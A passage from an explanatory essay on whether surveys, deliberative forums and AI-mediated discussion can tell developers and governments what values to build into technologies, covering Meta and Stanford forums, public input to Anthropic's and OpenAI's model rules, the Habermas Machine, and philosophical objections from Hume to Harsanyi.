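| The wearer controls when the glasses record | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| The glasses choose what to record but ask first | 41.3% | 46.0% |
| The glasses record without involving the wearer | 18.2% | 16.0% |
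| Workplaces and schools set their own rules | 62.7% | 80.4% |
| Governments set the rules for public places | 31.6% | 38.9% |
| There are no rules for public places | 35.8% | 24.3% |

Some of these changes are smaller than they look, because many people who first answered "don't know" had an opinion by the end. Support for government rules in public places rose by seven points, but the average rating of the idea hardly moved. Opposition to glasses that record on their own rose much more clearly, from 54.7% to 72.7%. Participants made an exception for disabled people, who might need to use the glasses to interpret their surroundings without asking permission each time.

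The event had a control group, but the published comparison covers only that group's opinions beforehand. Some of the changes in the table might therefore have happened without the event, as happened in Germany in 2023.

In the same month, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a forum on AI agents supported by Meta, Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of using them for medical and financial tasks, but less so if the user had to approve the final action. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, they also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of inferring them from location or language.

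It is hard to trace what the companies did with this advice. Meta says an earlier forum, on bullying in virtual worlds, played a direct role in one product change, a tool called mute assist that uses automatic speech detection in public spaces. It says other effects may take longer because the forums deal with long-term questions. A company can always name a feature that agrees with what participants said, so a better test of their influence would be whether it gave up something profitable because they objected.

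### Public input into the rules for AI models

Two AI developers have asked the public to contribute to the documents that describe how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to draft principles for a chatbot on the website Pol.is, where they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes the exercise as an attempt to capture the public's values.

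Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution" and trained a small model on it. About half of the ideas overlapped with those in the constitution Anthropic had written itself. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. The model did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's version, and showed less social bias. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, but it did not adopt the whole document for its products.

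In 2025, OpenAI ran a survey for its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive requests and explained their choices. They worked alone rather than deliberating as a group. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

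The 80% is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, a random ranking would score 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on data on human preferences, so it might agree with people fairly often even without the Model Spec. Similarly, an AI agent often matched the lottery choices of people it had no information about. Running the ranking model without the Model Spec would show how much of the agreement is due to the Spec's rules.

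Researchers and an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. OpenAI adopted some, including a clarification of its rules on political content. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), at that stage OpenAI did not adopt two things many participants wanted: political content tailored to particular audiences, and erotica for adults. OpenAI's reasons are sensible. Someone judging a single persuasive message has no reason to think about millions of them, and participants did not have to weigh erotica against child safety or the risk of emotional dependence.

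But a deliberative forum could have put these considerations to the public before they answered, whereas OpenAI supplied them itself afterwards. It also did not show the final proposals to the participants, and it was less likely to accept changes to the most authoritative rules. In 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still listed collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company was investing in. So far, both developers have taken suggestions from the public but made the decisions themselves.

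### Whether deliberation improves opinions

Defenders of deliberation think it moves people towards the opinions they would hold if they had all the relevant information and unlimited time. Nobody can observe those opinions directly, so researchers look for signs of them. Rowe (2008) reviewed how to evaluate deliberative exercises in *Analysis of a normative framework*, using "GM Nation?" as the test case, and called the evidence for their supposed benefits scant and most evaluations poor. The evidence is better now, though much of it comes from people who organise deliberative polls.

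Participants in the poll on AI glasses did learn something about AI. The share who could identify an accurate description of "frontier AI" rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who knew what it means for a model to "hallucinate" rose from 38% to 55%. But only 13% could say what kind of data language models use, up from 12%. Participants seem to have learned the vocabulary of the debate better than the technology. That knowledge may be enough to decide who should control a camera, but it is a poor basis for judging whether a safeguard will work.

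Discussion may also contribute less to changes in opinion than the word "deliberative" suggests. Fishkin and Luskin, in *The Academic debate*, treat the briefing, the small groups and the expert sessions as one package, so a change in opinion does not show which part caused it. The political scientists Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer (2003) measured opinions midway through an Australian citizens' jury on the future of a road through a rainforest. Most of the change happened while the 12 jurors were reading, listening to experts and visiting the site, before their formal discussions began. This was only one jury, but if the finding holds generally, a survey could get much of the benefit by giving people good information and time to think about it.

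That would make the choice of information, which organisers control, even more important. An advisory committee checked the briefing on AI glasses, but the proposals covered only who should control recording and who should set the rules, not whether companies should sell such glasses at all. Twenty per cent of participants agreed that the software moderating the discussions sometimes tried to influence the group.

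Participants also became more positive about AI's effect on their lives in all ten national samples in Meta's forums from 2023 to 2025, by 1 to 12 percentage points. They may have corrected exaggerated fears, or they may have warmed to AI after spending a weekend with it at an event Meta paid for. In 2023 the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 60% to 71% during the exercise. Giving half the groups a briefing written by the industry's critics would help to show how much the organiser influences the results.

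The optimism also did not carry over to other Americans. After the 2023 forum, 54% of American participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives. Two years later, the share in a new sample rose from 38% before discussion to 47% after it, still below the first group's share before its discussion.

Few studies follow people for long enough to see whether their new opinions last. One exception is America in One Room, a gathering of more than 500 registered voters in September 2019. The organisers selected both the participants and a control group by stratified sampling, according to Participedia. Fishkin and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that, about a year later, the two groups still differed in how they intended to vote and how they voted. They attribute this to a lasting increase in political engagement. The finding is weaker evidence that opinions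 about a technology would last, because people can stay more engaged while forgetting why they changed their minds about a particular policy.

Discussion can also make people's views more extreme, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people from two cities in Colorado, one liberal and one conservative, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Each discussion group included people from only one city. The liberal groups became more liberal and most of the conservative groups became more conservative, and members' views within each group became more similar.

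Deliberative polls seem to avoid most of this by mixing people with different views and giving them balanced material and a moderator. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues examined 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 deliberative polls and found no consistent or strong tendency towards the extremes. Nor did the groups generally adopt the views of their more privileged members. These researchers had an interest in the result, but the sample is large and the explanation is plausible. An open meeting about modified crops, where most of the audience already agrees, is much closer to the conditions in Colorado.

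Even if the participants' opinions improve, everyone else still has the opinions they had before. In Ireland, 64% of a citizens' assembly voted in 2017 to allow abortion for any reason, and the following year 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. Many of those voters had probably made up their minds already, so the result does not show that they followed the assembly. In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 people spent most of 2004 studying electoral systems and recommended a new one almost unanimously. The proposal won 58% of the vote in a 2005 referendum, short of the required 60%, and only 39% in a second referendum in 2009.

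In a survey experiment in Belgium, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) found that holding a forum could increase political support among the wider public if the government followed its recommendations, but could reduce it if the government ignored them. An AI company that asks for advice and then rejects the parts it dislikes may also lose public support.

### An AI mediator

Good moderators are scarce, and small groups can't include everyone. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a language model could do part of a moderator's work. They called the model the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

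About five people privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age. The model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose the best drafts. The participants, who never talked to each other directly, ranked these drafts and criticised the winner, and the model then revised it in response.

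The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred the model's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. After the process, agreement within groups had risen by about eight percentage points. The revised statements gave the minority's criticisms more weight than its share of the group would imply. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly with a sample chosen to resemble the UK population.

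The human mediators were ordinary participants whom the researchers had paid extra to write good statements, so the 56% doesn't show that the model would outperform a professional. Part of its advantage may come from fluent writing, since people can prefer a well-phrased compromise even if the process hasn't helped them understand each other. The model also didn't check facts or provide expert evidence. If everyone in a group is wrong about how long a database will keep their children's DNA, the model will help them agree on a statement that is also wrong.

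In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues discuss using such a system to involve far more people without giving up equality or serious discussion, and acknowledge that this would need more technical and empirical work. A useful experiment would be to give the same opinions to several mediators built on different AI models. If the groups reached different positions, the choice of mediator would be influencing the public's answer, as the choice of briefing does.

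## Whether measured values can justify a choice of technology

Even perfect information about what people value would not tell a government which technologies to pursue. Suppose that every parent in England wants a healthy child, and that sequencing newborns' genomes makes children healthier. The argument for sequencing might then be:

1. Most people value X (children's health).
2. Technology T (newborn sequencing) promotes X.
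3. So the government should pursue T.

The argument's premises are about facts, but its conclusion is about what someone ought to do. The Scottish philosopher David Hume pointed out in 1739 that such conclusions don't follow from facts alone. The argument needs another premise, such as "governments should promote whatever most people value", which no survey can show to be true. Even that premise is too simple, because sequencing could make children healthier while using up money that would do more good elsewhere.

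*The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper about AI systems that learn values from data, applies Hume's point to records of human choices. More records can reduce our uncertainty about what people choose, but not about what they ought to choose. One reply is that researchers can assume a moral framework, for instance that the best policy satisfies the most preferences, and use data to find that policy. The paper objects that the framework itself then needs a justification that data can't supply. That is true, but assuming a framework is still useful if researchers state the assumption so that others can dispute it, which many don't do. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on giving AI systems human values, and found that most did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in.

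People who try to explain why measured values can justify a choice of technology usually argue that satisfying preferences makes people better off, that public support makes a decision legitimate, or that widely shared judgments are evidence of what is right.

### Whether people are better off when they get what they want

Cost–benefit analysis mostly assumes that people are better off when they get what they want. This assumption is often reasonable, since most people know more about their own lives than an official does, but it fails when a preference depends on a false belief. A parent who refuses DNA sequencing because she wrongly thinks it could injure her baby wants her baby to be safe, and respecting her refusal does not make the baby safer.

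The usual reply is that we should go by the preference she would have if she knew the facts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution. It deals with simple misinformation, but it makes the survey only indirect evidence, because she answered without knowing those facts. Someone also has to decide which facts she should know.

Many preferences concern things outside the person's own life. Someone who wants a remote coast protected but never hears whether the plan worked is no better off if it did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of asking people whether they would enjoy an AI model that can generate copyrighted short stories. If most say yes, the total may be a fair measure of enjoyment, but some of the same people may think such a model would wrong the stories' authors.

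The American philosopher Mark Sagoff made this kind of conflict central to his criticism of cost–benefit analysis. He asked his students about a plan by Disney to build a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few wanted to visit the valley as it was, and many more would have gone to the resort, but almost all thought the government was wrong to allow it. Sagoff concluded that people have preferences as consumers, about what they want for themselves, and judgments as citizens, about what their community should do. He thought it was a mistake to put a price on both and add them up, because a citizen's judgment can be right or wrong and has to be tested by argument.

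Economists can reply that their surveys already include people's views as citizens. The Alaska interviewers, for instance, asked how people would vote on a plan to protect a coast that most of them would never see. But the amount someone would pay for an outcome doesn't show whether their opinion is correct, just as a jury couldn't reach a fair verdict by asking what each juror would pay for an acquittal. Sagoff's distinction is more useful for deciding what to ask in a survey than for deciding which policy is right. A government writing a rule for everyone should ask people about the rule rather than about what they buy for themselves.

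### Preferences adapted to deprivation

A sincere, well-informed preference can still be a poor guide to someone's welfare. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster discussed people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to want less, because the fox doesn't notice what has happened to him.

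The Indian economist Amartya Sen cited a survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Among widowers, 48.5% described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, and Sen thought they had learned not to complain. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a village in southern India who had no reliable supply of clean water and had not thought this was wrong until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. If officials had asked these women before the programme to choose between a water pipe and a telephone mast, the officials might have found little demand for the pipe.

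Nussbaum's answer was a list of things that every person should be able to have or do, including good health, whatever they say in a survey. Outsiders could use such a list to overrule poor people who know exactly what they want. In the village, the women's informed preferences agreed with the list, since they complained once they could compare their lives with others. A defender of preferences could cite this case, but someone may know that other people have clean water and still not think of it as something for her.

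Adaptation can also be healthy, as it may be for wheelchair users who rate their lives highly. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take existing preferences at face value when inequality has shaped them. But an official can't tell from low demand alone whether this has happened. The official could install water pipes in a few villages, let people use them for a year, and then offer the choice again. If the women still preferred the mast, their answer would be much harder to dismiss.

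### Whether public support makes a decision legitimate

A mistaken decision can still be legitimate if the people who made it had the right to do so. Savulescu and colleagues argue that in a democracy, a law can be legitimate without majority support if citizens had a part in the process, for example by electing the legislators. They add that when officials are still choosing between policies, public support for one is a reason in its favour, though other reasons can outweigh it.

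Surveys have a modest role in justifying a choice of technology. Unlike voters, respondents usually don't know that they are helping to make a decision, and they can't remove the pollster if they dislike the result. Majority support also doesn't entitle a government to mistreat a minority. If most people wanted to sequence the genomes of only immigrants' babies, their support would not make the policy acceptable.

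Minorities can lose influence even when everyone has an equal say. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes a method for turning 18 million choices by 1.3 million Moral Machine users into decisions for self-driving cars. The method estimates how much weight each person gives to each feature of an accident, then averages the weights. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer and Heidari, 2023) studies this kind of averaging with two groups whose members agree among themselves. When the groups disagreed, the smaller one got its preferred decision less often than its share of the population would warrant, and this shortfall grew as the groups' views moved further apart.

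A simple case with two features shows why. Draw each group's weights as an arrow, with an angle θ between the arrows, and let α be the minority's share of the population. The average arrow lies at an angle φ from the majority's, where

tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

If the accidents are spread evenly over all combinations of the two features, the minority wins φ/θ of the disputes. A minority of 30% wins about 26% of them when the arrows are at right angles, but only about 13% when the angle between them is 150 degrees. Feffer and Heidari found that if both groups misreport their preferences to get their way, there may be no stable outcome, and the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome that does exist.

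Sometimes there is no majority view to follow. Suppose a health service can afford only one of three technologies, and three equally large groups rank them as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Newborn sequencing | Cancer scanners | Fall alarms |
| Workers without children | Cancer scanners | Fall alarms | Newborn sequencing |
| Pensioners | Fall alarms | Newborn sequencing | Cancer scanners |

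Parents and pensioners prefer sequencing to scanners, parents and workers prefer scanners to alarms, and workers and pensioners prefer alarms to sequencing. Two-thirds of the public would therefore replace any technology the service chose with one of the others, although each group's ranking is consistent. If officials hold two votes, the result depends on which two technologies they compare first. If they start with scanners and alarms, scanners win and then lose to sequencing. If they start with sequencing and scanners, sequencing wins and then loses to alarms.

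Such cycles are probably uncommon. If each voter's ranking were random, a large electorate would produce one about 9% of the time, and real opinions are usually more orderly. But in 1951 Kenneth Arrow, who later helped to lead the panel on contingent valuation, proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet four conditions that most people would consider reasonable: it always produces a consistent ranking, follows unanimous preferences, compares any two options without regard to the others, and doesn't let one person decide everything.

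Officials could also ask how strongly people feel. Suppose the parents give sequencing 10 points, scanners 9 and alarms 0, the workers give scanners 10, alarms 2 and sequencing 0, and the pensioners give alarms 10, sequencing 1 and scanners 0. Scanners then win with 19 points, ahead of alarms with 12 and sequencing with 11. Adding the points breaks the cycle, but it assumes that a pensioner's 10 points represent as much concern as a parent's, and officials can't tell from the answers whether they do.

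### Whether shared judgments are evidence of what is right

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who described voting cycles in 1785, also found an argument for trusting majorities. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each person has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time.

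The value of agreement as evidence therefore depends on whether people are more likely to be right than wrong about a moral question, and whether they reached their views separately. Savulescu and colleagues note that people once almost universally held views about women, race and heretics that most of us now regard as terrible errors. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer suspects that many of our moral intuitions come from "discarded religious systems" and customs that once helped groups to survive. If millions of people learned the same prejudice from the same culture, their agreement is little better evidence than one person's opinion.

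Savulescu and colleagues reply that moral theories also depend on intuitions, but those of fewer people. Philosophers have unusual backgrounds, and experiments suggest that the wording of a question can sway them too. Ignoring the public could therefore replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". In their view, a common intuition supports a moral claim unless there is reason to think it comes from bias, and the support is greater if people in different cultures share it. This is a fair reply to someone who trusts philosophers' intuitions but not the public's. However, cultures can share a bias (most societies have been patriarchal, for example), and their agreement is then weaker evidence than it looks.

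### If moral truth doesn't depend on what people think

Some philosophers believe that moral truths, like truths of arithmetic, don't depend on anyone's attitudes. On this view, satisfying people's preferences could be good for them, but surveys could not establish that it is. People might also prefer things that have no value. Shared moral judgments could be evidence of what is right, much as several people's memories of an accident are evidence of what happened, but only if something makes those judgments tend towards the truth. This view affects the argument from legitimacy least. People may have a right to govern themselves even when they govern badly, so officials can have reason to follow the public without assuming that it is right.

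Others believe that what is right depends on what people would endorse under ideal conditions, such as being fully informed and impartial. On this view, surveys are more closely related to moral truth, because people's idealized values would start from their present ones. Satisfying a preference matters if people would still endorse doing so under those conditions, which may exclude preferences based on prejudice or hopelessness. Public support makes a decision legitimate if people would endorse the procedure behind it, and they would probably insist on some protection for minorities in case they belonged to one.

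A survey records what people think under ordinary conditions, rather than what they would think with full information and unlimited reflection. A good deliberative forum comes somewhat closer to that ideal, but a weekend with a briefing is still far from it. People with different starting points might also reach different conclusions after unlimited reflection, in which case there would be no single answer for a survey to approximate.

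### Technologies that change people's values

People's values can change after they start using a technology, so the timing of a survey matters. *Exploring value change* (de Wildt and Schweizer, 2022) cites research on the "safe cigarette", which had a better filter and less nicotine. Its introduction led people to redefine healthy behaviour as smoking safer cigarettes instead of not smoking. If a survey had then asked whether the new cigarette was healthy, respondents would have judged it by a standard that the cigarette had helped to lower.

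Technology can also make a value more demanding. When people first wore Google Glass, an early type of smart glasses, some people around them felt it invaded their privacy even when it was not recording. Rules about data would not have resolved this objection, because the people who objected wanted to sit at a dinner table without facing a camera.

Suppose that 40% of people approve of a technology before its launch and 70% approve ten years later. This rise could have several causes, so it doesn't by itself prove the technology's supporters right, though they will say it does. Perhaps people found that their fears were exaggerated, which would be a good reason to give more weight to the later figure. But they may also have forgotten what life was like before, come to depend on the technology, or absorbed its maker's advertising.

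Kanwal and Tran think that AI developers should try to govern how their systems change people's preferences, not only satisfy the preferences people have now. They want people to endorse these changes on reflection, without being manipulated. This is a better test than counting approval before or after the launch, but the technology has already changed the person reflecting. For example, someone who became an obsessive fan of a band because of a recommendation system may be delighted with the result. Researchers could learn more by delaying the technology in some randomly chosen places and comparing the reasons people give in places with and without it, though they would still have to judge which reasons were good.

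### Harris's objection and the threat of refusal

The British philosopher John Harris, who wrote *The Immoral Machine*, has called the work on the Moral Machine "useless". He thinks it outrageous that a survey of preferences might determine whom cars kill. He rejects every step of the argument he attributes to the researchers, in which they find out what the public would prefer, present that as popular acceptance, treat the acceptance as moral permission, and conclude that companies may program cars to kill some people to save others.

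Harris is right that acceptance is not permission, because the people a car might hit have not agreed to anything and a majority can't waive their rights for them. But his reconstruction is unfair to the Moral Machine's creators, who have said that experts should make the rules. According to Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, the creators think ethicists' work would be useless if their recommendations were too far from what ordinary people accept.

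Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan explain in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* that even if ethicists agreed on the best rules for a machine, people who disliked the rules could refuse to use it, and its benefits would be lost. They could decline to buy a self-driving car, withdraw from organ donation, or vote against judges who use algorithms in sentencing. The researchers' earlier surveys suggest how strong this reluctance can be. Participants rated their willingness to buy a self-driving car on a scale up to 100, and the typical rating was 50 for a car that would protect them and their families and 19 for one that might sacrifice them.

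Such rules are already in use in organ donation. Two American programmes that matched living kidney donors with patients scored each possible donation. Until 2016, one gave 2 points if the patient was between 6 and 17 years old and 3 points if the patient and donor were at the same medical centre. The other gave 100 points for age and 25 for the centre. Donors can understand this difference, and some might withdraw if they thought the scoring was unfair.

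Bonnefon and colleagues take no position on whether governments should adapt the rules to the public or try to change the public's mind, but they argue that officials need to know what people will accept in either case. This is a good reason to collect the data, whether or not the public is right. A planner who expects half of all buyers to refuse a car has to allow for that, even if she thinks they are mistaken.

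However, the threat of refusal doesn't morally justify the rule that buyers want. If buyers refused any car that didn't favour their own ethnic group, the practical problem would be the same, but few people would think manufacturers should give in. Refusal also gives customers the most power, while pedestrians can't opt out of other people's cars. Governments can limit that power. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that if people are reluctant to buy the more ethical car, the state could offer them incentives or even compel them.

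Some refusals may also come from misunderstanding. An algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend can't generally satisfy two common standards of fairness at once if one group reoffends more often than another. Either the same score means different risks for the two groups, or the algorithm wrongly labels a larger share of one group as dangerous. Bonnefon and colleagues guess that far more people have heard such algorithms called racist than know about this trade-off. If a refusal would come from misunderstanding, officials who want to avoid it would do better to explain the choice than to run another poll.

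### Collective reflective equilibrium

Savulescu and colleagues try to use public preferences without simply obeying them. They start from reflective equilibrium, a method that the American philosopher John Rawls first outlined in 1951. A person compares her judgments about particular cases with her general principles and adjusts both until they fit together. For example, someone who believes in giving everyone an equal chance may notice that this would mean tossing a coin to decide between saving one person and saving five. She can accept the coin toss or revise her principle to take into account how many people would be saved.

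In the collective version, the judgments come from the public and the principles from several moral theories. The aim is to recommend a policy, so nobody has to settle which theory is true. The procedure has four steps:

1. Screen the data. Discard answers that depend on wording or mood, and check that the sample represents the population.
2. Compare the remaining preferences with several serious moral theories and other widely accepted principles.
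3. Deliberate, with members of the public where possible, and then among officials and experts.
4. Recommend a policy, which goes through the normal democratic process.

A preference that fits several theories has a strong claim to shape policy, but one that nearly every reasonable theory rejects should have no influence, however popular it is. Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no set method for handling preferences that some theories support and others reject, though they suggest giving more weight to theories that capture more of the public's views.

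They apply the procedure to the Moral Machine using three theories. In their account, Kantians hold that human dignity forbids trading some people's lives for others'. Utilitarians want the greatest total well-being. Contractualists ask what rule people would choose if they did not know which person in the accident they would be.

| Preference | Moral Machine users | Kantians | Utilitarians | Contractualists |
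|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more lives | Strongly in favour | Against | In favour | In favour |
| Spare the young | Strongly in favour | Against | In favour | In favour if the age gap is large |
| Spare women | Weakly in favour | Against | Against | Against |

Both an argument from self-interest and survey responses support saving more lives. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu, 2025) gives the example of a rescue boat that can reach either one sailor or five. Someone who doesn't know which of the six she will be has a 5 in 6 chance of survival if the boat goes to the five, and a 1 in 2 chance if the captain tosses a coin. In one of Savulescu's surveys, only 2 of 109 people chose the coin toss.

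Sparing the young is more complicated. Suppose that only one of two people can be saved, a 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or a 60-year-old who would live another 20. Someone equally likely to be either can expect 30 more years under a rule that favours the younger person, 20 under a coin toss, and 10 under a rule that favours the older one, so contractualists and utilitarians both favour the younger person. But when respondents chose between patients who would live to 40 and 41, they tended to prefer a coin toss, so a rule that always favoured the younger person would be too crude.

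The preference for sparing women fails because sex is not relevant under any of the three theories. A preference for one's own ethnic group or religion would fail for the same reason, even if everyone shared it.

### Whether the theories do all the work

The survey of millions of people does not change the recommendations on number of lives, age or sex. Without the public's column in the table, two of the three theories still favour saving more lives, two still favour the young in at least some cases, and all three still oppose sparing women over men.

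Savulescu and colleagues could reply that public support makes a policy more legitimate even if the theories would have recommended it anyway. They also expect public preferences to matter most when reasonable theories disagree. If the table included only Kantianism and utilitarianism, the two would disagree on saving more lives, and public preferences would decide the matter. But the result would then depend on who chooses the theories. For example, adding Harris's view, on which everyone who wants to live has an equal claim until about 70 or 80, would turn the theories' two-to-one split on age into a tie.

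The theories also overlap. Savulescu and colleagues cite research in which people who did not know who they would be in a scenario made much the same choices as utilitarians. Agreement between contractualists and utilitarians may therefore add little to the support of either one alone.

The screening step is just as open to dispute. Savulescu and colleagues judge that the Moral Machine's data are probably robust, partly because users who saw only pictures answered much like those who saw text. But the Moral Machine made users choose a victim. In Bigman and Gray's second study, which allowed equal treatment, 61.1% of participants wanted cars to treat young and old equally, and 38.8% wanted them to save the young, while 81.6% still wanted them to save more lives. If the screeners prefer this study, they will find that the public agrees with the Kantians on age, and the case for sparing the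 young becomes much weaker.

Even that result needs interpretation because, as Paulo and colleagues point out, "equal treatment" could mean either ignoring people's personal features or choosing at random. Random choice would kill the larger group about half the time, which hardly anyone wants. A follow-up survey could settle what respondents meant, which moral theories can't do.

Savulescu's later paper gives a case where public opinion seems to guide theory. A hospital can save either a 35-year-old or a 50-year-old, each of whom would then live another 20 years. Utilitarians have no reason to prefer either patient, and Harris would treat them equally, but the people Savulescu's team surveyed strongly favoured the younger one. Savulescu suggests that the younger patient deserves more because she has had less of a good life. The survey may have revealed a consideration that the theories missed,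 but someone who looks for long enough might find a principle to fit any popular preference. Savulescu acknowledges that it is not exactly clear how to decide whether to revise the theory or the intuition. Without a rule for this, two careful committees could start with the same data and recommend opposite policies.

### Preferences as the basic unit of value

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a more basic objection to this approach. They argue that people form preferences from reasons and values such as health, honesty or freedom, so preferences are not the source of value. People can use rational choice theory to work out how to satisfy the preferences they already have, but not to decide whether those preferences are worth satisfying.

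They therefore treat survey answers only as evidence of what matters. If most people who rate an AI model's answers don't notice antisemitic remarks, averaging their ratings will produce a model that makes such remarks. Developers might do better to give more weight to the ratings of people the remarks would harm, who are also more likely to recognise them.

Defenders of preferences have a mathematical argument on their side. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a planner who prefers one option to another whenever everyone else does. If the planner and all the individuals also have complete and consistent preferences, including preferences about risks, and agree on how likely the outcomes are, the planner must in effect maximise a weighted sum:

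U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here U₁ to Uₙ represent each person's preferences, and the weights w₁ to wₙ determine how much each person counts. Harsanyi thought the weights should be equal, since a planner who might turn out to be anyone would have no reason to favour a particular person.

The theorem is valid, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that its conditions hold. Many people have incomplete preferences; someone may be unable to rank life in a poor democracy against life in a rich dictatorship, for example. Comparing one person's gain with another's loss also requires a moral judgment that the mathematics doesn't supply. A preference theorist can accept both points and still argue that rough comparisons are better than none, since a health service, for example, must decide whether to spend its budget on a child or a pensioner even if it refuses to compare one's gain with the other's loss.

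The preference theorist can also count only informed preferences, or only preferences about people's own lives, which would exclude a racist's wish that others suffer. This answers many of the objections, but each restriction needs a reason. The reason can't be that most people prefer it, because then a racist majority would still get its way, so the theorist is relying on values other than the satisfaction of preferences.

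Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have people negotiate standards for each use of a technology and justify them to everyone affected. This approach faces a version of the same problem, since someone has to judge which objections are reasonable, and what people will agree to depends partly on what they want. But the two approaches can lead to different policies. Suppose most parents would like the NHS to keep their children's genomes for research, and a minority strongly object. A preference theorist would estimate how strongly people care, add up the preferences for each policy, and choose the one with the higher total, which might mean keeping every child's data. Negotiators would look for a rule that neither side could reasonably reject, such as letting each family decide and letting the children delete their data when they grow up.
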